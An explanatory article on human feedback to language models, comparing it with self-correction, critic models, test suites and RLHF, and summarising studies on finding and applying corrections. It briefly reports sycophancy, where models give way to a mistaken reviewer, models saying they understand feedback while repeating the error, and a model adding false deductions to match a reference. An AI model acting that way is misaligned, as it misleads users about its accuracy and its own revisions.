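# Human feedback on language model output: correcting errors, steering style, and how it compares with automated review

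## How human feedback on model output works

In human feedback on language model output, a person, called the reviewer, reads what a model has written and responds with a judgement, comment, instruction or edit. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. A critique is a written comment on what is wrong with an output, and often on how to fix it, and the new output the model generates afterwards is called a revision.

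A user writes a prompt and the model generates an output. The reviewer, usually the same user, reads the output and types feedback. The application sends this feedback to the model together with the earlier conversation, and the model generates a revision, which the reviewer can accept, reject or criticise again. The company that runs the model may later use the exchange as training data, though many exchanges are never used this way.

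Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 and found that users refined earlier answers in 85.7% of them. The sample excluded single exchanges, so the share among all chats must be lower. Users expressed preferences about tone and style in 22.7% of the conversations and checked facts in 8.7%, although the latter figure misses any checks they made outside the chat.

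### Why a correction changes the next output and not the model

What a model is likely to write depends on its weights and its context. The weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The context is all the text that the application supplies with a request, including standing instructions, the conversation so far, the draft, and the reviewer's latest message. The model conditions on this text, meaning that the probabilities of the next words depend on it. When a reviewer writes that a date is wrong, the comment joins the context and changes what the model is likely to write next, without changing the weights.

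OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", so a developer has to resend earlier messages for them to have any effect. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default and adds that developers may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. A model can therefore revise a draft it never produced, since the draft is more text in the context. Both companies can also store a conversation so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but OpenAI still bills the earlier messages as input.

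A correction in one chat therefore has no effect in the next unless something carries it over. ChatGPT's memory feature carries some things over, and it also works through the context. According to OpenAI's *How does reference saved memories work*, the application may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones.

Changing a model's weights takes training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and that by default it does not train on data from business products or its developer interface. Even after an opt-out, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button permits OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that when a user clicks either button, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and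 may train on it. The reviewer sees no change in the current model, because any effect comes with a later version, mixed with the effects of many other conversations.

### Forms of feedback

Feedback varies in how much it tells the model. Consider a short draft with one factual error and one questionable phrase:

> The Great Fire of London broke out in a bakery on Pudding Lane in September 1666. It burned for nearly two weeks and, quite incredibly, destroyed some 13,000 houses.

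The fire burned for about four days. A reviewer who notices could respond in any of these ways:

| Form of feedback | The reviewer's message | What the model must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | "This is wrong." | Which claim is false, and the true one |
| Where the error is | "The mistake is in the second sentence." | Whether the duration or the number of houses is false, and the true figure |
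| What the error is | "The fire did not last anything like two weeks." | The true duration |
| How to fix it | "Correct the duration. It burned from 2 to 6 September." | The wording |
| Direct edit | Replaces "nearly two weeks" with "four days" | Nothing |
| Style directive | "Cut 'quite incredibly' and keep the tone neutral." | The wording; the factual error stays |

Feedback ranges from "this is wrong" to a direct edit, and the closer it is to an edit, the more of the work the reviewer does instead of the model. Anyone with a vague suspicion can write "this is wrong", but making the edit requires knowing how long the fire lasted. Vaguer feedback can also lead to new errors, because a model told only "wrong" may change the number of houses, which was correct. A style directive, an instruction about how text should sound rather than what it should say, is not on this scale, because a model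 can follow it perfectly without correcting the false claim.

Feedback from real users is less tidy. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 logged conversations. Feedback made up more than half of the messages at later turns, and praise was rare. Their categories include telling the model it is wrong and correcting it, telling it so without a correction, asking for missing information, and rephrasing the original request. A user who rephrases a request may not say that anything was wrong, so the model has to infer the objection by comparing the two prompts.

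More detailed feedback is not always worth collecting. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, reports an analysis of a public dataset of human preferences, scores and written comments. Simple choices between two outputs held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference, and the scores and comments added only a little. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the analysis was trying to recover a preference. The survey concludes that a choice alone is not enough to locate the faulty step in an argument or to state a style requirement.

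### Automated counterparts and RLHF

Each part of the reviewer's work has an automated counterpart, and automated review means any checking done without a person. In self-correction, a model tries to find and fix errors in its own output without outside information. Typically, the model receives a second prompt to examine its answer and then answer again. The obvious worry is that the same weights produce both the error and the review.

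A critic model is a language model prompted or trained to critique another model's output. The prompt can be simple. Under the critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the model must stay neutral on whether the answer is right, flag an error only if it can identify a specific factual mistake or fallacy, and not comment on style. If it finds no error, it must output "No errors found.", and it may not supply a new answer. That study concerns self-correction, which differs from using a separate critic only in that the same model writes both the answer and the critique.

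A model judge is a language model that scores an output or picks the better of two. Developers can use its verdicts in place of human ratings to compare systems or label training data. A judge might return only a score, such as 4 out of 10, while a critic might comment that the fire did not last two weeks.

A test suite is a set of programmed checks, such as running code on known inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. The checks are consistent and easy to repeat, but they cover only what someone has specified. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in conversations with a service agent built on GPT-5.2. A program marked each conversation by comparing the final state of a database with the expected state. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures to be successes,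 and 33% of those marked as successes to be failures or partial successes. Later audits found faults in this version of the benchmark, which may account for some of the disagreement.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements to change a language model's weights. In its common form, people see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a score r such that the difference r(A) − r(B) predicts how likely people are to prefer A to B. Finally, they adjust the language model's weights so that its outputs receive higher scores. The finished model can answer new prompts without a reviewer present. The basic method uses only people's choices, not their reasons, though other methods train on written feedback.

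*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of earlier work, defines human feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a judgement, which may be a number, a ranking or a sentence. The practice is older than the chatbots. Researchers used star ratings to improve machine translation in 2018, rankings of summaries in 2019 and 2020, and rankings of responses to general instructions in 2022. Many richer formats have appeared since, but *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* finds that most large training pipelines still rely mainly on choices between two outputs.

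### When review raises accuracy

Review can make a set of answers worse. Suppose that a share a of the answers is right at the start. The reviewer flags a share d of the wrong answers, and the model fixes a share f of those it is told about. Review also spoils a share b of the right answers, for example because the reviewer objects to something true and the model gives way. Right answers that survive contribute a(1 − b) to the final accuracy, and repaired ones contribute (1 − a)·d·f, so

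**accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)·d·f**

Suppose 70% of the model's answers are correct at the start (a = 0.70) and the model fixes 60% of the errors a reviewer points out (f = 0.60). All the numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A careless reviewer who catches 30% of the errors (d = 0.30) and spoils 10% of the right answers (b = 0.10) leaves 0.630 + 0.054 = 0.684 of the answers correct, slightly below the starting point. A careful reviewer with d = 0.90 and b = 0.02 leaves 0.686 + 0.162 = 0.848 correct. The model's ability to carry out a correction, f, is the same in both cases.

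Review improves accuracy only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones, that is, if (1 − a)·d·f is greater than a·b. This condition is harder to meet when the first drafts are better. The careless reviewer would break even by spoiling 7.7% of the right answers at a = 0.70, but less than 1% at a = 0.95.

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) use nearly the same accounting for self-correction, but they split b into how often a right answer triggers a revision and how often that revision ruins it. The split shows how selective a reviewer must be to break even. If revision ruins half of the right answers it touches, and the other values stay at a = 0.70 and f = 0.60, the reviewer must flag wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones.

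*MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, includes a test in which five models without an extended reasoning stage reviewed their own answers with no human involved. Self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233, a net loss of 2.1%. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model had found fault with something correct. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, as one would expect when more of the easy questions had been answered correctly to begin with.

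Repeating a poor review does not make up for its quality either. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that each round has a fixed chance of keeping a right answer and a fixed chance of repairing a wrong one. Accuracy then settles at a limit that does not depend on the starting accuracy. If all questions are alike, the limit in the terms used here is d·f / (b + d·f), which is about 0.64 for the careless reviewer and 0.96 for the careful one. Fixed rates are a strong assumption for a human reviewer, who gets tired and also learns.

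Measurements of these quantities can mislead because experiments usually extract the model's final answer by program and count an answer the program cannot read as wrong. If the first answer is unreadable and the second is not, the score rises even though the reasoning may be no better. Chen and colleagues separated changes in readability from changes in the answers themselves in a study of self-correction by models with 0.8 billion to 550 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, changes in readability outweighed changes in the answers. In a smaller test of two very large models, measured accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 percentage points, but the net gain among answers readable both times was zero. Researchers who report a gain from review therefore need to check that the answers themselves changed.

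### Simulated feedback and what it leaves untested

To measure d, f and b, an experimenter must know which answers are right. Once an answer key exists, a model or program that holds the key can also write the feedback, which is then called simulated feedback. Simulated feedback costs little, can be repeated exactly, and lets the experimenter give the same critique to many models. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes testing with real users as the gold standard but costly, and argues that simulated users can be an effective substitute.

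But a simulator with the answer key cannot miss an error through ignorance, and it has little reason to object to a right answer, so in the formula d is close to 1 and b is close to 0 by construction. Such an experiment measures f, the share of flagged errors that the model repairs, when critiques are accurate and usually clear. It does not show whether a person would have spotted the error, how vaguely they would have described it, or what happens when the person is mistaken and the model agrees anyway, a form of sycophancy.

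Simulators without the key also differ from people. Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 participants with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. The service agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, and lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users. The researchers attributed the lower rates to those models' weak grasp of the role-playing instructions. As a simulated rater, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task.

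When the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits moved closer to theirs, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The participants were playing assigned roles, and complaining to an airline's service agent differs from correcting an essay, so the size of the gap may not carry over to written critiques. Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators useful for broad comparisons between systems. They recommend repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the systems rank in the same order.

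## Finding the mistake

Experiments with simulated feedback mostly skip the step of finding the error. A model reviewing its own output has to find the error itself. Experiments since 2023 have found that self-correction often fails at this step, although newer models fail less often and on different kinds of error.

### Self-correction with and without the answer key

Several early papers reported that models became better at reasoning tasks by reviewing their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of these gains to the use of a program that compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. The model therefore retried only its wrong answers and could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

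Huang and colleagues repeated the reviews, with and without the answer key, on school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). No person gave feedback in either version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after up to two rounds of review.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with the key | Reviewed without the key |
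|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the key, accuracy fell in every row. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy, and rewording the review prompt did not turn the losses into gains. When GPT-3.5 changed a maths answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. The collapse on CommonSenseQA probably has to do with the format, since the wrong options often look relevant and asking the model to find problems pushes it towards another option. The format may also inflate accuracy in the version with the key, because a model that gets another try only when its choice was wrong has fewer options left to guess from.

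Some gains attributed to self-correction came from fuller instructions. In one earlier experiment on constrained writing, the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### Separating finding from fixing

A model that fails to correct itself may have missed the error, or found it and been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had generated for five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, at least three people with no special expertise read each piece and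 marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth task, which involves closing brackets in the right order.

The mistakes were obvious. In one example, the model had to sort four words and dropped "hypochlorite" from the list halfway through. Yet when five models had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none, the best, GPT-4, was right only 52.9% of the time. When models reasoned about each step separately, they more often reported mistakes in reasoning that had none. Tyen and colleagues suspect this is because each additional check is another chance to find fault.

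The researchers tested whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake when a program gave it the location from the annotations. The model kept the steps before the mistake, generated a different step in its place, and continued from there. It received no explanation of what was wrong. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
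|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Using the mistake's true location led to between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many repairs as using a random one. Simply pointing to the mistake, as a reviewer does by writing "the mistake is in the second sentence", therefore helps a good deal, because the model can keep the sound steps and rewrite only those after them. But the paper's title overstates the result, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every task even with the exact location. One possible reason is that the procedure went back only once, so any new mistake in the rewritten steps remained.

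Pointing out the wrong step also turned some right answers wrong, because a few answers had been right despite a wrong step. The estimates of how often this happened are rough, as most tasks had only 45 right answers. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the object-tracking task the procedure would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower a starting accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

Models from 2024 were much better at solving problems but still poor at finding errors in solutions. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models wrong step-by-step solutions to maths problems and asked for the first wrong step, both with and without a correct reference solution. The reference raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54.5% to 63.6% on school-level problems and from 39.3% to 43.7% on harder ones. Llama 3.1-405B, which solves 96.8% of the school-level problems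 in a standard test, located 62.4% of the errors in such problems when given the reference. Random guessing would find 18.3% of the errors in the easier set and 9.5% in the harder one.

Comparing a wrong solution with a reference solution is difficult when the two use different methods, because a step in one may have no counterpart in the other. Most models did better when they first rewrote the reference to follow the wrong solution's method, and Llama 3.1-405B improved from 39.5% to 47.9% on the harder problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for maths problems, did worse. In one example that Srivatsa and colleagues examined, it copied the wrong step into its "corrected" version and then added false deductions until the ending matched the reference answer. Across the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to find the error in a solution to it.

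### The same error in two places

These tests don't show why a model misses an error in its own output. It may lack the knowledge to recognise the error, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes the two by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In Tsui's example, the user first asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the second version, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. The model corrected the user's mistake but ended its own reply without a correction.

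The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths problems and 448 harder ones. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the final answers with the key. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

**blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the same error in the user's message)**

A model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error was in the user's message, but in only 20% when the error was in its own output, would have a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without an extended reasoning stage was 64.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that let the experimenter write the start of the reply, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Missing knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the models could often correct the same error in a user's message.

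Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's output, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 11.7% correct answers to 86.8%, slightly more than it achieved with reasoning on. "Wait" doesn't identify the error or its location, so in these cases the models needed only a cue to check their output again.

The proposed cause is the training data. Datasets used to train models to follow instructions consist mostly of polished answers, which human raters prefer. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hold on". In the ordinary datasets, at least half of the examples contained none, while the median was 30 in one dataset generated by reasoning models and 170 in another. The ordinary datasets contain few replies that start wrong and then correct the error, so a model trained on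 them is likely to follow a wrong sentence with more text that agrees with it.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, nearly all of them on subjects other than maths. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though the benchmark is largely maths. This is good evidence that the models lacked a habit rather than mathematical knowledge. However, the blind spot is a ratio, so a model can have a small one and still correct itself poorly. When the error was in its own output, the retrained model still solved only 36% of the school problems and 23% of the harder ones.

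Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that models have some unused capacity to detect errors. Tsui measured how the internal activity of two small models differed between the two placements of the error. Shifting the activity towards the "user's message" state made both models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so the word probably works by a different mechanism. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a separate internal signal of confidence in an answer. The paper explains that such a signal is needed because the probabilities that selected an answer favour it by definition, so they cannot mark it as wrong. The signal predicted which errors a model could correct when nothing in the model's outward behaviour did.

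The benchmark does not show that users can replace review with the word "Wait". Every item in it contains an error, so the 89.3% does not measure the harm the word might do to correct answers, which was the main problem in the 2023 experiments. The errors were also planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught those in their own output, but they may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, in which case a cue to look again would do little.

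### Models that correct themselves while reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and their training rewards working that reaches the right answer, even when it includes mistakes that the model then corrects. In Tsui's tests, these models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. The general claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date. By the time a person reads a reasoning model's answer, the model has already reviewed it to some extent.

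It is less clear whether a further review helps. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares self-correction methods on commonsense questions, maths and programming. In one method, Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that check its answer and then answers them. Averaged over the models, this raised accuracy from 75.1% to 79.3% on a set of maths problems but lowered it from 80.0% to 78.5% on CommonSenseQA. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy doubled from 18.6% to 37.4%. That gain looks suspicious because GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing should score 25%. A lower starting score suggests that the marking program couldn't read some of the first answers.

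CorrectBench also reports that, on three of the hardest tests, Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, review raises accuracy only if fewer than about 84% of the answers are right to begin with. The balance of corrections to new errors is much better than in 2023, but a strong model may already score above 84% on ordinary questions.

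Tie and colleagues conclude that additional self-correction brings only marginal gains for reasoning models, because these models already correct themselves. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model. Tsui treats a later release of the same model as an ordinary one and found that "Wait" raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%. QwQ-32B, which is clearly a reasoning model, gained considerably on most of the tests.

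Newer results suggest that the type of task matters more. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on satisfiability puzzles, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by going through the conditions one by one. Self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without turning any right answers wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 97% to 100%.

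A model reviewing its answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, has no checklist to go through. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5% during review, but it changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, so it had mostly swapped one guess for another. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about one percentage point, changing 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Across the subtasks of another benchmark, self-correction helped more where answers were easier to verify, although two other models rated how verifiable each subtask was.

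Stronger models' errors may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a study by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose errors were deeper. If so, a reviewer of a current model will see fewer obvious errors, and the remaining ones will be harder for the reviewer too.

### Review in a fresh session

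If a model overlooks errors because they are in its own output, a simple remedy is to paste the draft into a new conversation, without the exchange that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The four conditions were one review in the original session, a second review in that same session, a review in a fresh session, and a review in a fresh session that also had the original request. A program matched the model's findings to the planted errors.

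Song scored the reviews with F1, a measure that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were planted errors. The fresh session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for the second review in the same session, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the fresh session's lead over that could easily be due to chance. In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that the fresh session had a clear advantage over all the alternatives. Song withdrew most of that claim after finding that the advantage came from one of three runs and that the records of another run could not be verified. Song kept only the claim that a second review is better in a new session than in the original one.

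Even this comparison is flawed, because the fresh sessions produced their reviews in English and the original sessions in Korean. The low scores matter more to someone deciding whether to rely on such a review. In a fresh session, the model found an average of 1.4 of the five errors and reported 3.1 other problems, some of which may have been real. It found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the contextual ones, such as advice that would not work in the reader's environment.

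Song also had Claude review the paper. A fresh session found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that did not match the results. A later session that focused on the references found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of 15 entries, which the first review had missed. This is an anecdote, but it shows that telling the model where to look, as in "check the references", can help even without naming an error.

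### Where the pointer can come from

A model that has the knowledge to recognise its mistake may only need a cue to look again, and a reasoning model may not need a cue at all. A program can check explicit requirements, such as those in the satisfiability puzzles, more reliably than a model or a person can. A failed test shows the model that something is wrong, and often roughly where.

A model that lacks a fact can get it from an outside source, but not by rechecking its own answer. In the CorrectBench test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a method that looked up evidence corrected 47.1% of the wrong answers and made 4.5% of the right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification, which used no outside source, did worse on both measures. A wrong date for a historical fire is this kind of error, and a search can find the correct date without a person's help if something prompts the search.

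A second model is useful if it finds errors that the first one misses. Copies of the same model are not the best candidates. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to school maths problems, and they reached 83.0% accuracy after two rounds. Taking the most common answer from the same number of independent attempts gave 88.2%, so a simple vote worked better than criticism. Tyen and colleagues trained a small model to locate mistakes and tested it on tasks unseen during training. It did better on four of the five tasks than the much larger PaLM 2 model that had produced the reasoning, but its best accuracy was 37.7%. Their simulations suggest that such a model must be right about 60% to 70% of the time before the share of wrong answers it fixes exceeds the share of right answers it spoils. Critics trained on far more data, such as those that look for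 bugs in code, are more likely to reach that accuracy.

A person has to point out the mistake when it depends on something only that person knows. If a user asked for a summary for schoolchildren and got one for historians, every sentence may be true and the summary may pass every test. The models that Srivatsa and colleagues tested tended to locate misreadings of a question well after the step where they occurred, and in Song's fresh sessions Claude missed contextual errors more often than any other kind. Automated review can check for such errors only if the user puts the missing information in the prompt or in a critic model's instructions. Feedback on where the mistake is also has to be right more often than not, whoever gives it, and even correct feedback doesn't help if the model doesn't act on it.

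## Getting the model to apply a correction

A reviewer can find a mistake, describe it correctly and still get a bad revision. Suppose the draft about the Great Fire of London contains this sentence:

> The fire burned for nearly two weeks and destroyed some 13,000 houses, about 1,000 a day.

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three recurring failures when people correct a model by chat. When the reviewer writes that the fire burned for only four days, the model may ignore this and write "nearly two weeks" again. It may correct the duration but also change the number of houses, which was right. Or it may write "four days" but keep "about 1,000 a day", although 13,000 houses in four days is more than 3,000 a day.

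### Ten rounds of accurate feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested how much models improve when the feedback is close to ideal. When a model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback and the model tried again, for up to ten rounds. The model had all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. A program masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback, so the model still had to work it out. Correct answers were never sent back for review, so the test measures only how well models repair errors. The models tested were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning.

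Seven of the nine tasks were competition maths (AIME 2024), a broader set of maths problems (MATH-500), two trivia sets (TriviaQA and PopQA) and three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA). The other two were multiplying five-digit numbers in decimal and in base 16.

Jiang and colleagues compared three grades of feedback on the Llama models. The lowest grade was only a notice that the answer was wrong. For the middle grade, the tested model wrote the feedback itself, with access to the correct answer. For the highest grade, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. Accuracy after the last round rose with each grade. The table gives the gain from the lowest grade to the highest, in percentage points.

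| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7 (to 73.3%) | 10.6 (to 96.5%) |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 26.7 points means eight more solved. Each GPQA question has four options, so a model that picked a new option each time it was told it was wrong would answer every question correctly by the fourth attempt. Maverick finished at 85.9% after up to ten rounds of such feedback. On the multiple-choice tests, the models often returned to the same one or two options, including ones the feedback had already rejected.

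Even with the best feedback, the models did not become as accurate as they could have. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, after which accuracy levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared the final scores with a ceiling, the accuracy of an ideal model that made full use of the feedback it received. The best models finished 15–25% below the ceiling on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started much higher on AIME, at around 50%, but its accuracy levelled off too. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model got above 20% on multiplication in base 16.

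To find out why errors persisted, the researchers had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, classify the questions that Claude never got right on four of the tasks. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and at most 30.8% to the feedback itself. Two people labelled 50 errors from each task, and their labels matched o4-mini's 96% of the time.

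These shares may still be too high. One example of resistance that the researchers chose was an MMLU question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. GPT-4.1 mini advised it to review the timeline and look for the crop that came first, but gave no reason against wheat, and Scout answered wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to wheat breeding in Mexico, so the answer key may be wrong.

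### Which answers resist correction

Confidence is the best predictor of resistance that Jiang and colleagues found. They had a model answer the same question 50 times and grouped the samples by final answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the different answers, the semantic entropy is

**H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)**

H is 0 when all the samples agree and rises as they spread over more answers. Feedback corrected almost none of the wrong answers where H was low, and between 40% and 80% of them where H was high. An early version of *FEEDBACK FRICTION* ruled out overconfidence, which it measured by the probability of the words in the answer, but the published version reverses that finding. The result is a correlation, however, and a model may be confident because it has learned something false, lacks a fact, or is right when the answer key is wrong.

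The results did not support other explanations. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant to correction on questions about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The number of reasoning steps in a problem made little difference. The models also got stuck on different questions, so a few impossible questions can't explain the plateau.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain it either, if the models' replies can be taken at face value. When the researchers asked the models whether they understood the feedback and whether they would update their view, over 95% of the answers to each question were "yes", but the next attempts often repeated the error. So a revision that opens by thanking the reviewer for the correction is no evidence that the model has applied it.

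To make two Llama models try new answers, the researchers had them generate 25 in each round and discarded any that had already failed. This helped somewhat and worked better than only raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, but accuracy stayed below the ceiling.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has newer figures on an easier task, resolving the particular problem the feedback describes. A large and a small model each revised flawed responses with and without the feedback. The researchers had deliberately introduced faults into some of the responses, and others were naturalistic.

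| Responses | Model | Problems resolved without feedback | Problems resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced faults | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Introduced faults | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Naturalistic | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Naturalistic | Small | 26% | 53% |

The small model gained more from feedback than the large one but still left nearly half of the naturalistic problems unresolved. The large model resolved most problems without being told what they were, which fits the evidence that newer models can often correct their output just by reviewing it again. A revision can resolve the stated problem and still be wrong elsewhere, so the high resolution rates do not show that models now reach the ceiling Jiang and colleagues calculated.

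### Editing the draft instead of describing the error

When a reviewer corrects a model through chat, the faulty text stays in the context alongside an instruction that contradicts it. Choi and colleagues instead propose in-place feedback, in which the reviewer edits the wrong passage in the model's reply, deletes any later text that depends on it, and has the model continue from that point. Tyen and colleagues similarly restarted a model's reasoning at its first mistake, but with in-place feedback the reviewer also supplies the corrected words.

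In tests without human participants, Choi and colleagues compared in-place correction with ordinary chat on maths, science, general knowledge, programming and logic puzzles. For all but the puzzles, GPT-5-mini used the answer key to write critiques that pointed to the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without giving away the final answer. In the chat version, the tested model received the critique as a message. In the in-place version, GPT-5-mini also turned the critique into an edit and deleted the text that depended on the error.

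The researchers also tested a halfway version to find out which part of the method mattered. It sent the same edited draft as a new chat message, with the whole earlier conversation still in the context. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the end of nine rounds of feedback.

| Test and model | First answer | Chat | Edited draft sent by chat | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
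| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

In-place feedback did best in every row, but for different reasons. On GPQA, used here without answer options, most of the gain (nearly all of it for Gemma) came from showing the model an edited draft. On the maths problems with Qwen, the edited draft did not help while the old conversation remained, and all of the gain came from continuing in a clean context.

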